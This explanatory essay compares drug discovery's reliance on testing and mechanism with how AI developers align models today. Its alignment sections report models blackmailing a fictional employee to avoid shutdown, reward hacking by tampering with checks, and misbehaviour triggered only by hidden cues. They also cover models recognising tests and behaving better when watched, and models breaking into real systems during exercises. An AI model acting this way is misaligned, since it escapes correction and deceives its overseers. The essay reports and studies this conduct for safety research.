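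Part of the explanation is that torcetrapib had effects unrelated to its target, CETP. It raised blood pressure and levels of aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. It also raised blood pressure in rats, which have no CETP, so blocking CETP cannot have been the cause there. *High-Density Lipoprotein* questions whether this explains the whole failure. It calculates that the side effect would have had to increase deaths by about 125% to cancel the expected benefit and produce the observed harm. This calculation is crude because such percentages can't simply be added. Its stronger argument is that a later CETP blocker, dalcetrapib, did not raise blood pressure and still did not reduce deaths from heart disease. The developers were probably wrong both about what their molecule did and about how much raising HDL cholesterol would help.

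Torcetrapib had unintended effects as well as its intended one, as did RG7800, risdiplam's forerunner, which damaged animals' retinas. Researchers had to count heart attacks and deaths to learn whether torcetrapib's benefits outweighed its harms.

### TGN1412

The German company TeGenero developed the antibody TGN1412 to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. It knew the drug's exact target, a protein called CD28 on the surface of the immune system's T cells. A T cell normally needs a signal from a substance it recognises, as well as one through CD28, before it responds strongly, but TGN1412 could activate T cells almost entirely through CD28. In animals, similar antibodies mostly multiplied a type of T cell that restrains the immune system, which is the desired effect when treating an autoimmune disease.

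On 13 March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received the antibody at about the same time. Their dose was about one five-hundredth of what monkeys had tolerated. Within 12 to 16 hours, all six were in intensive care with a massive release of inflammatory signals, according to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*. They all survived, some with permanent injuries.

Regulators soon ruled out contamination and a faulty batch. Because the monkeys' CD28 might have differed from the human protein, researchers sequenced it in 25 monkeys. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* reports that the part outside the cell was identical to the human version and that the antibody attached to both about equally well, but the monkeys' T cells still did not react.

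The macaque tests probably missed the danger because of a difference in effector memory cells, the experienced T cells that the body keeps after an infection so that it can respond quickly. These cells keep CD28 on their surface in people but lose it in macaques, so in macaques the antibody had nothing to attach to on the cells that probably did the damage. *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model* adds that laboratory rodents are also a poor guide, because they live in such clean conditions that they do not develop these cells. The difference in T cells may not be the full explanation, because the antibody's other end also interacts with immune cells, and *Living in LALA land?* suggests that researchers have underestimated that end's role.

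TeGenero's choice of monkeys was reasonable, because their version of the drug's target, CD28, matched the human one. Its scientists didn't know that another similarity mattered more. Knowledge of the mechanism could still have helped them choose the first dose. Later calculations suggested that the dose they gave was enough to occupy about 90% of the volunteers' CD28, which is a lot for an antibody designed to activate T cells so strongly. After an official inquiry, European regulators advised companies to base the first dose of such drugs on the smallest amount likely to have any effect in people, and to treat one volunteer and wait before treating the next.

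### Do mechanisms count as evidence?

Evidence-based medicine, a movement named in the early 1990s, ranks types of evidence by reliability. Randomised trials usually come near the top and reasoning about mechanisms at the bottom, and supporters often cite CAST to explain why.

Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argue that establishing a cause requires evidence that the supposed cause and effect are correlated and evidence that a physical mechanism connects them. A correlation can have many other explanations, including chance, bias and a third factor that causes both, and evidence of a mechanism helps to rule these out. Their idea has since grown into a broader theory called evidential pluralism.

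The philosopher Jeremy Howick, who defends a version of the evidence-based view, argues that good comparative studies can be enough to show that a treatment works. Drugs like the general anaesthetics support his argument. Russo and Williamson's defenders can reply that the theory requires only evidence that some mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. This reply makes the theory consistent with the example but also weakens the theory, because a large, well-run trial with a clear result is already good evidence that something connects the drug to the outcome.

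Howick would still count reasoning about mechanisms as evidence when the chain from treatment to outcome has no serious gaps and allows for the body's complexity. The theory that CAST tested would fail this test because of the gap between suppressing extra beats and preventing deaths. But gaps are much easier to see in hindsight, and torcetrapib's developers had genetic evidence for the link in the chain that later looked weak.

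Supporters of the usual ranking also think that studies of mechanisms are more prone to bias than trials are, but *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* rejects the idea that such studies are of lower quality as a class.

Howick has the better case on whether a drug helped or harmed the people in a trial, since researchers can count the outcomes. Russo and Williamson's position is stronger when doctors want to apply the result to other patients. CAST included only people who had had heart attacks, but many doctors now avoid flecainide in other kinds of heart disease as well. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that this goes beyond the evidence. Whether the extra caution is wise depends on whether the same mechanism makes those hearts vulnerable.

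Mechanisms are also better evidence of danger than of safety. Researchers can suspect a harm once they find one way a drug could cause it, but to rule harm out they would need to know everything the drug does. In 1999, before the first large trial of rofecoxib had reported results, a research group found that drugs of this type reduce a substance that helps prevent blood clots, and warned that this might endanger the heart. The European Medicines Agency guideline likewise lists a drug's known properties, and its resemblance to other drugs, as possible reasons to test more patients or for longer, but never as reasons to test fewer.

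### When testing is enough

The failures of testing suggest four conditions under which people can rely on it without knowing a drug's mechanism.

First, the test subjects must resemble the later users in the ways that affect the harm. Rats did not resemble human embryos closely enough to reveal thalidomide's harm, and macaques did not resemble people closely enough to reveal TGN1412's. Judging resemblance takes some biological knowledge. Trials in people greatly reduce this problem because the subjects are the right species, but they don't remove it, since many trials leave out pregnant women, frail old people and patients who take several other medicines.

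The harm must also be frequent enough to detect, given the size of the trial and how often the same thing happens without the drug. Researchers could detect the thirty extra deaths in ILLUMINATE only because they had thousands of similar patients for comparison. How small a risk a trial must rule out depends on the stakes. A doctor may accept a possible risk of 1 in 1,000 from a drug that prevents many more deaths than that. If a harm were so bad that even one case in a million uses was unacceptable, a trial would need about three million people without a single case to rule out that rate with the usual 95% confidence.

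Third, the harm must appear while somebody is still looking for it. In 1971, doctors in Boston traced a rare vaginal cancer in young women to diethylstilbestrol, a hormone their mothers had taken during pregnancy. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken it, compared with none of the mothers of 32 women without the cancer. The patients were 15 to 22 years old, so even a perfectly run trial would have had to follow the children for two decades to detect the harm.

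Finally, researchers must limit the harm done during testing. A drug mostly affects the person who takes it, and researchers can choose how many people take it. If TeGenero had treated one volunteer and waited a day, five of the six would not have been injured. Fialuridine's harm was harder to limit because the damage built up unnoticed and continued after the last dose. Spacing out the patients by several months might have saved some of them, but it would have meant a much slower trial of a drug that, for the first eight weeks, seemed to be working.

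## How does drug discovery now combine the two strategies?

Most drug companies now deliberately combine design and screening. They use what they know about a disease to choose a target, a test or a group of patients, then screen or design many molecules and find out in human trials whether they chose well. Using human genetics to choose targets is the best-supported of these approaches. Screening in diseased cells has transformed the treatment of cystic fibrosis, and a psoriasis drug designed with the help of software is awaiting an FDA decision. Knowledge of disease has improved the choice of what to test, but it has not replaced testing in patients, except in one narrow case in cystic fibrosis.

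### Using inherited differences to choose a target

Each parent passes on one of their two copies of a gene almost at random. If some people inherit a version that makes a protein less active, researchers can compare their health with other people's to learn roughly what a drug that blocks the protein would do. This natural experiment resembles a randomised trial that began at conception.

The best-known example is PCSK9, a protein that reduces the liver's ability to clear LDL cholesterol from the blood. In 2006, researchers in Texas reported that 2.6% of the black participants in a long-running American heart study had a mutation that disabled one copy of the gene. Their LDL cholesterol was 28% lower than that of the other black participants, and their risk of coronary heart disease was 88% lower. Companies developed antibodies that block PCSK9, and the FDA approved the first two in 2015.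 In a trial with more than 27,000 patients, one of these antibodies lowered LDL cholesterol by 59% but reduced heart attacks, strokes and similar events by only 15% over about two years. The genetic evidence correctly indicated that blocking PCSK9 would help, but not how much, because the mutation acts for a lifetime and these patients started treatment after decades of damage.

*Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* calls PCSK9 an outlier, so a broader count is more informative. Matthew Nelson and colleagues made one in 2015 and estimated that genetic evidence doubles a drug's chance of getting from human trials to approval. Nelson also worked on a larger count by Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*. They listed 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease that a company had tried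 to treat through it. A pair had genetic support if researchers had linked the target's gene to that disease or a very similar one, and 7.3% of pairs did. The team then calculated

relative success = (success rate with genetic support) ÷ (success rate without it)

Supported projects were 2.6 times as likely as unsupported ones to get from the start of phase 1 to the market. If 10% of unsupported projects succeeded, about 26% of supported ones would, so roughly three in four supported projects would still fail.

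The advantage was smallest in phase 1, which mainly tests whether people tolerate the drug, and usually largest in phases 2 and 3, where drugs fail if they don't help patients. One would expect this pattern if genetics shows which proteins matter in a disease. Good management is a less likely explanation, because researchers discovered most of the genetic links too late for managers to use them in choosing projects.

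But that timing also means the count doesn't show how much a company would gain by choosing targets this way. King, Davis and Degner (2019), who work for the drug company AbbVie, partly address this in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* by testing whether genetic evidence predicted later results. It did for diseases caused by a fault in a single gene.

These single-gene diseases also had the highest relative success in the 2024 count, at 3.7. For common diseases, researchers usually compare the DNA of many thousands of people. A variant they find may lie near several genes, so they can't be sure which gene matters. The size of a variant's effect on the disease made no clear difference to relative success. A drug can almost shut down a protein that a variant may alter only slightly.

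Minikel and colleagues use type 2 diabetes to show how much the success rate among drugs in trials differs from the chance that a newly discovered gene will lead to a drug.

| How researchers linked the gene to type 2 diabetes | Genes | Targets of marketed drugs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited single-gene forms of diabetes | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Common variants known before 2020 | 217 | 1 | 0.46% |
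| Common variants found since 2020 | 645 | 2 | 0.31% |

Many of the newer genetic discoveries have had little time to lead to a drug. When genetic evidence prompted a project, the first trial came 13 years after the discovery on average, and drugs that succeeded were approved after 21 years. Companies have also been slow to change what they work on. Genetic evidence supports 4.8% of the pairs now in human trials, compared with 4.2% of those no longer in development, a difference that could be due to chance.

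Genetic evidence can also help predict side effects. Minikel and Nelson (2025), in *Human genetic evidence enriched for side effects of approved drugs*, found that a side effect was twice as likely if researchers had linked the target's gene to a similar trait. This evidence can predict only harm that comes from acting on the target, so it could not have revealed that torcetrapib, the failed cholesterol drug, would raise blood pressure through an effect unrelated to its target.

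### Screening in cells that have the disease

Cystic fibrosis results from faults in CFTR, a protein that forms a chloride channel in the cell surface. Without working channels, thick mucus builds up in the lungs. Researchers identified the gene in 1989 and learned that different mutations break the channel in different ways. With the mutation G551D, the channel reaches the cell surface but rarely opens. With F508del, the most common mutation, the protein folds badly and the cell destroys most of it before it reaches the surface.

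From this, chemists knew what had to change, but not which molecule would change it. Researchers at Vertex Pharmaceuticals therefore tested large collections of compounds on cells with a faulty CFTR gene, using a fluorescent dye that responds when charged particles cross the cell's outer membrane. They then checked promising compounds on airway cells from patients. Vincent and colleagues count this as phenotypic screening because the test measured whether the channel worked and didn't require a compound to attach to a particular site. The screens yielded "potentiators", which help the channel open, and "correctors", which help the protein fold and reach the surface.

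The potentiator ivacaftor helped patients with the G551D mutation, and the FDA approved it in 2012. It had also improved the F508del channel in several cell models, but *Regulation of CFTR Biogenesis by the Proteostatic Network and Pharmacological Modulators* reports that it did not work on its own in patients with two copies of that mutation. Ivacaftor opens channels that are already at the cell surface, and hardly any F508del channels get there.

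Vertex therefore combined ivacaftor with a corrector, lumacaftor, and won approval for the pair in 2015. According to *Cystic Fibrosis*, patients could blow out 2.6 to 4% more air in one second, a standard measure of lung function. A newer combination of ivacaftor with two correctors, tezacaftor and elexacaftor, raised this by about 11%, and the FDA approved it in 2019. *Unraveling the Mechanism of Action, Binding Sites, and Therapeutic Advances* describes how elexacaftor came from another large screen followed by extensive chemical improvement.

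In many phenotypic projects, researchers have to identify which protein their compound acts on. With the CFTR drugs, they already knew the protein but had to find out where the drugs attached and what they did to it. Lumacaftor fits into a pocket in one section of CFTR and makes that section more stable. *Top Selling (2026) Small Molecule Orphan Drugs* cites a 2022 study which found that elexacaftor alone only partly corrected how the sections of the F508del protein fit together, and that adding a corrector such as tezacaftor completed the repair. Patients had been taking the combination for about three years when the study came out. The finding helps explain why two correctors work better than one, and chemists can use such results to design drugs for the mutations that don't yet respond.

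Laboratory results can sometimes replace a new human trial. In 2017, the FDA extended approval of the cystic fibrosis drug ivacaftor from 10 mutations to 33, largely because cells with the additional mutations responded to it in the laboratory. Some of these mutations are so rare that a normal trial would be impractical. The agency already knew the drug's safety record and could compare the laboratory results with trial results from patients with other mutations. Cell tests had been misleading about ivacaftor alone for F508del. They were more reliable for mutations that leave some channels at the cell surface, so researchers needed to understand what each mutation does to know when to trust the tests.

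### AstraZeneca's five Rs

AstraZeneca, a British-Swedish drug company, tried to apply this kind of reasoning to all its projects. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) reviews the company's small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010 and names the five technical factors that mattered most to success: the right target, tissue, safety, patient and commercial potential. Project teams had to ask whether the target matters in the human disease, whether enough of the drug reaches the relevant organ, how far the useful dose is from a harmful one, which patients are most likely to benefit, and whether the drug would be worth selling. The first four questions require biological knowledge, but teams answer them largely with experiments.

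AstraZeneca adopted the 5R framework in 2011. BioCentury's *AstraZeneca says 5R framework increased productivity* (2018) reports that the share of drug candidates that got through phase 3 rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016.

This is weak evidence that the five Rs caused the improvement. *Impact of a five-dimensional framework on R&D productivity at AstraZeneca*, the company's own account, acknowledges that the company's productivity was below the industry average in the first period. Companies tend to reform after a bad run, and if the run was partly bad luck, the next one will usually be better anyway. Suppose a company's true success rate is always 10% and it tests 25 candidates in each period. It has a 27% chance of getting one success or none in the first period, which would look like a rate of 4% or less. Its success rate would then seem to more than double even if the second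 period were only average. It would have about a 10% chance of at least five successes in the second period, a rate of 20% or more. Testing more candidates would reduce the effect of luck but not eliminate it.

Drug approvals rose across the whole industry after 2010, and AstraZeneca may have moved towards easier projects at the same time. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) points out that the results cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug, so they don't show how the scheme would perform with new biology. The Pharma Letter's *AstraZeneca boasts of quadrupling of R&D productivity at biotech unit* (2018) notes that the company's own staff wrote the report. A comparison with similar companies that did not reform in the same years would be more convincing. The five questions are still sensible, and the genetic counts independently support asking the first.

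### A psoriasis drug with a proven target

People call a drug "AI-discovered" if software chose its target, designed its molecule, or both. These are very different achievements. Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, is the most advanced drug often given this label, but its target was already well known.

TYK2 is a kinase that helps pass on signals from IL-23, one of the substances that drive skin inflammation in psoriasis. People who inherit a less active version of TYK2 are less likely to get the disease. Scientists at Bristol Myers Squibb looked for compounds that stopped immune cells responding to IL-23, and compared the results with data on which kinases each compound affected. Some of the successful compounds attached to a regulatory part of TYK2. This part varies more between similar kinases than the usual target, the ATP pocket, so chemists could block TYK2 and spare the others. The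 company developed deucravacitinib, sold as Sotyktu, to attach there and launched it in 2022.

Nimbus Therapeutics designed zasocitinib to attach to the same part of TYK2, using software from the company Schrödinger. Much of that software uses physics to calculate how tightly a molecule should bind, so "AI" describes it only loosely. Takeda bought the drug for $4 billion at the end of 2022, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s $4B Nimbus Bet Pays Off*.

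Takeda tested zasocitinib against a placebo and an older pill, apremilast, in two phase 3 trials with 693 and 1,108 patients. *Once-Daily Pill Zasocitinib Clears Psoriasis at Toughest Sites* (Atta, 2026) gives the results at week 16.

| Share of patients | Zasocitinib | Apremilast | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear or almost clear skin | About 70% | 30–32% | 11–13% |
| Completely clear skin | About 25–33% | Under 5% | Under 1% |
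| Any adverse event | 62.1% | 50.5% | 46.9% |
| Serious adverse event | 3% | 1.5% | Under 1% |

Regulators will have to weigh the large benefit against the higher rate of adverse events. In a separate trial, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at week 16, compared with 14% on the older drug deucravacitinib. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that the FDA has begun a priority review and should decide in mid-March 2027.

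Because both drugs block TYK2, the difference between them probably comes from the molecules or the doses. Zasocitinib is therefore a good example of how much molecular design can matter even when the target is well established. It provides almost no evidence that software can choose a target, since genetics and an approved drug had already shown that blocking TYK2 helps. It also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the software, because Nimbus's chemists could learn from earlier work on the same protein.

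### A lung drug with a new target

Rentosertib is a harder test of AI because software helped choose both its target and its molecule. Insilico Medicine, which uses generative AI to find drugs, developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills people within a few years of diagnosis. Existing drugs can slow the scarring but not reverse it.

Insilico's software ranked possible targets using data from scarred tissue, maps of how proteins interact, and published papers and patents. American Pharmaceutical Review's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* reports that the kinase TNIK came top in one ranking. Researchers had already linked TNIK to scarring processes, so the software was partly sorting through what people already knew, but no approved drug had shown that blocking TNIK would help patients. A second program then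 generated molecules to fit the protein's pocket, and researchers tested the drug in cells and animals. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing a drug candidate.

That is fast by industry standards, but not unprecedented. Insilico Medicine (2025) gives a usual range of two and a half to four years, and says it typically makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules per project. Cushman and Ondetti took a year and a half and about 60 compounds to get from their paper-and-pencil model to captopril.

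After safety tests in healthy volunteers, Insilico ran a phase 2a trial with 71 patients at 22 sites in China. Researchers randomly assigned the patients to take a placebo or the drug at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day for 12 weeks. The main purpose was to check safety. PUMCH's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025), an account from the Beijing hospital that led the trial, lists diarrhoea and abnormal liver function as the most common side effects, each in 14.8% of patients. The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients taking 60 mg once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in those on the placebo.

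The difference of about 119 millilitres is promising, but each group had only about 18 patients. Two patients, one of them in the placebo group, each had readings before treatment that differed by more than 600 millilitres, so their starting points were uncertain. In a group of 18, an error of 600 millilitres in one patient shifts the average by 33 millilitres, more than a quarter of the apparent benefit. Insilico also analysed the results without those two patients. Zuojun Xu, who led the trial, said that larger studies would have to confirm the findings.

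Insilico also found that blood levels of proteins associated with scarring fell in patients on the highest dose, and that these changes correlated with better lung function. The company presents this as support for its theory about TNIK. The finding suggests that the drug acts on the disease process, but the heart drugs in CAST also had the predicted effect of suppressing extra heartbeats, and more patients died on them than on placebo.

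Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* acknowledges that faster discovery is worth nothing if the drugs fail in trials. In July 2026 the company announced a phase 3 trial that will compare its drug rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients. Each patient will take part for 52 weeks, so the full results cannot arrive before the second half of 2027.

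## How are AI models aligned today, and how much of that rests on understanding?

AI developers align their models mainly by testing them, training them further when they misbehave, and testing them again. Their understanding of why a model misbehaved is usually an educated guess, which helps them choose what to try next. Tools for looking inside models have also exposed tests that no longer worked, but nobody can yet use these tools to show that a model is safe. Developers therefore depend heavily on the quality of their tests, which is harder to judge than in medicine. A drug company can finish with a trial that counts heart attacks and deaths, whereas an AI developer has to test for the worst behaviour in made-up situations.

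### The working loop

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a fairly full account of how it aligns them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes four steps that have become standard there. Researchers find a bad behaviour and propose a cause. They test that explanation, for example by training one model with a suspect set of exercises and another without it. They then try fixes and look for ones that also improve results on a test unlike the training data. Finally, they apply the best fixes to a full-scale training run and watch for expected and unexpected changes.

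A fix usually changes either the data or the reward. The data are example conversations or documents that the model learns to imitate. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model to increase the reward, a score that may come from people's preferences, another model's judgement or an automatic check. A faulty reward can lead to reward hacking, in which the model learns to score well without doing the task properly, for instance by tampering with the check.

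Trying many fixes and keeping the ones that score best is empirical screening. Proposing a cause for a problem involves some reasoning about mechanism, but the proposed cause is usually a gap or error in the training data, not something researchers have traced inside the network. This mixture of reasoning and screening resembles James Black's work on beta blockers, in which he used reasoning to set the goal and found the molecule largely by testing.

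AI models can now run this loop themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each automated researcher searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour on one chip, and repeated this to improve scores on safety tests. The best methods also worked on a test the automated researchers had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

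The team gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to tackle the same faults, and their methods did worse than the automated researchers' methods. Starting the automated researchers from the humans' ideas didn't help either. Expert insight may add little when a fault is easy to measure and fixes are easy to try. But the team chose such faults deliberately, and Scannell's point about drug screening also applies here, since a faster search is of little use if the test is a poor guide to what matters.

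### Training on the test and training on reasons

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model with access to company email learns that it is about to be shut down and that the employee responsible is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless he called off the shutdown.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for this behaviour in the Claude 4 models. The alignment training might have accidentally rewarded it, or it might have spread from training meant to improve other skills. Or the alignment training might have left a gap, so the model fell back on patterns from the text it first learned from, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI. The team now thinks the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of the alignment training had consisted of ordinary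 chats in which the model had no tools. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, as if the training had attached good behaviour partly to one character. Further reinforcement learning made the misbehaviour rarer, which would be surprising if that training had caused it.

The team tried to fix the problem in experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the untuned models they were built from. The main test averaged the results of three scenarios that tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers first generated thousands of similar temptations, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did nothing wrong, and trained Sonnet 4 on them. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

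They got much further by changing how the assistant explained itself. When generating the examples, they added an instruction to think carefully about ethics and human oversight, then deleted it before training. The assistant still resisted every temptation, but it gave its ethical reasons more often. Training on these examples cut the rate to about 3%.

The most efficient data looked quite different from the test. In these examples a user faces the ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and the AI has no tempting action to take. The table gives sizes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

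| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Cases like the test, with good actions | About 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with good actions and better reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

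The last two rows look equally good, but the model that had learned from the advice misbehaved least overall on a separate automated audit, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on the audit. They saw the same pattern in released models. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases like the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from those cases, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods.

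A model can learn to resist one kind of temptation without changing how it behaves elsewhere, because many internal rules would produce the same good answers on the training examples. The advice data rule out the narrowest of these rules, because a model that has only practised advising other people can't do better when it faces temptation itself unless it has learned something that applies to both.

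It is less clear what that something is. The team thinks the advice teaches ethical principles and not just correct answers. But in the last step of producing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, so the subject of the conversations was not enough on its own.

The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs behaving well. In one experiment, training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Many of the stories showed characters handling difficult conversations calmly and setting healthy limits, but the researchers say any stories about kind, ethical AIs might have worked as well.

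OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had less success with a similar idea. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents about either aligned or misaligned AIs, and the choice made no substantial difference on realistic tests. But Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models could learn different values from identical alignment training, depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand. The two teams used different documents and tests, so their results don't contradict each other, but they do show that researchers can't yet predict which documents will work. Kutasov and colleagues report the same problem with their own methods, which they mostly can't explain in terms of what happens inside the model.

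### What would make an alignment test a good one?

The predictive validity of an alignment evaluation would be the correlation, across candidate models, between the test score and how well each model behaves in real use. Measuring it would require many models and a good record of what each one did after release, including rare and hidden harms. Developers have few models to compare and try not to release the ones that fail. Drug researchers have the same problem with the compounds their tests reject. AI developers instead check one test against another, as Kutasov and colleagues did with the audit.

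Training a model repeatedly against a test makes the test less informative. Suppose that in real use a model meets ten equally common kinds of temptation and gives in to each 20% of the time, and that the test covers only one of them. One repair removes a cause common to all ten, so the rate falls to 2% everywhere. Another repair works only on the kind in the test. The second model still gives in 20% of the time to the other nine, so its overall rate is

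(2% + 9 × 20%) ÷ 10 = 18.2%

Both repaired models score 2% on the test, though one is about nine times as likely as the other to misbehave in use. The test gave a fair idea of the model's general behaviour before the repairs, but not after them. Kutasov and colleagues call direct training on a test risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

Drug tests also become less informative when chemists optimize for a high score, but each compound stays the same from one test to the next. Training changes the AI model itself and can use thousands of examples that resemble the test.

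Developers can protect a test by keeping similar cases out of the training data, but this protection weakens each time they use the test to choose between datasets. A team that tries fifty datasets and keeps the one with the best score is also selecting for the quirks of the test. Kutasov's team compared many datasets on its temptation scenarios, so the better result on the audit is stronger evidence for the advice data than the fall to 1% on those scenarios.

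The same caution applies to a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of the temptation tests, but Kutasov and colleagues warn that this doesn't guarantee good behavior in other situations. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the misbehavior rate only for situations drawn from the same pool as the tests.

### Misbehaviour that appears only on cue

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure computer code without warning the user also made it praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow fault to much worse behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested three proposed remedies and found that, after each one, a model could show no misalignment on standard tests but still retain some.

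One remedy is to dilute the bad examples with good ones, but the model can still give misaligned answers to prompts related to the bad examples. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which the fish dishes, 20% of the total, all contained a poisonous ingredient and the other dishes were all safe. They then tested it on prompts unrelated to cooking. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry. A remark about being bored on a fishing trip drew misaligned answers 8.7% of the time, while the same remark about a road trip drew none.

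The effect was larger with insecure code. The team mixed the code with ordinary helpful conversations and asked the usual test questions with and without a harmless instruction to write the answer inside a piece of Python code.

| Model | Share of insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, standard test | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
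| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Even when only 5% of the training data was insecure code, models still showed some misbehaviour in this format. Another remedy, training on good conversations after the insecure code, had the same weakness. After 10,000 of these conversations, models could pass the standard test but still misbehave when a question contained hints of code.

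The third remedy is inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction that makes the bad behaviour in training examples seem acceptable, such as permission to cheat on a coding task, so that the model is less likely to generalize from that behaviour. In these experiments, instructions of a similar form could later trigger the misbehaviour, even when they had the opposite meaning. The problem shrank but did not disappear when the model trained on answers it had written itself or on examples that included reasoning. This matters because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train its own models.

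These were small experiments with deliberately bad data, and the remedies reduced misbehaviour even when the cue was present. But real training data can also contain a few bad examples among many good ones, and developers can't count on filtering them all out. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

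Dubiński and colleagues found the cues because they knew what was in the training data. Someone who had never seen the recipes would have had little reason to ask about fishing trips. Knowing how a model was trained can therefore improve testing even when nobody understands the network itself. But the largest models have far too much training data for anyone to read.

### Models that recognise a test

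A test is also a poor guide if a model can tell it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. It became a practical problem in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a Google DeepMind team, explains that the model had become much better at recognising the tests and at choosing the most ethical action when it did.

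Anthropic's safety report on the model was its first to use interpretability tools. Researchers gave the model two contrasting prompts, represented its internal activity on each as a long list of numbers, and took the difference between the two lists as a rough signal for "this is a test". They then subtracted that signal from the model's activity during the alignment tests. With the signal weakened, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

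Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that internal patterns the researchers associated with "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training and became active when the model read the emails in a blackmail test. Suppressing these patterns made the model mention being tested much less often, and in some cases it then misbehaved more. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model for deception, could not rule out that the model's awareness of being tested explained part of its good results.

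The 8% is not a precise estimate of how the model would behave in real use. Subtracting a pattern can disturb other things in the network, and the DeepMind team considers it a core difficulty to show that reduced awareness, rather than such side effects, caused a change in behaviour. But even with a very incomplete understanding of the model, the researchers showed that nobody should take the 0% at face value.

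Anthropic's training may have contributed to the problem. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on cases like its temptation tests. Training on thousands of artificial temptations could plausibly teach a model to recognise when a temptation is artificial, although the team doesn't report testing this. Haiku 4.5 recognised the tests too. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic as saying it withheld the full results because it did not trust them to represent behaviour in real extreme situations.

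A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that can look for this. One copy of a model learns to describe a pattern of internal activity in ordinary language, and another learns to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. If the second copy succeeds, the description must contain much of the information in the pattern. In Anthropic's pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model appeared to recognise a test without saying so.

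Models' awareness of being tested has continued to grow. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, mentions being tested far more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use. So far the company has seen only modest effects of this awareness on the model's behavior.

### Real break-ins during simulated exercises

Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognised a test. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude models did damage while treating real systems as part of an exercise. All four happened during cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve hidden text. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

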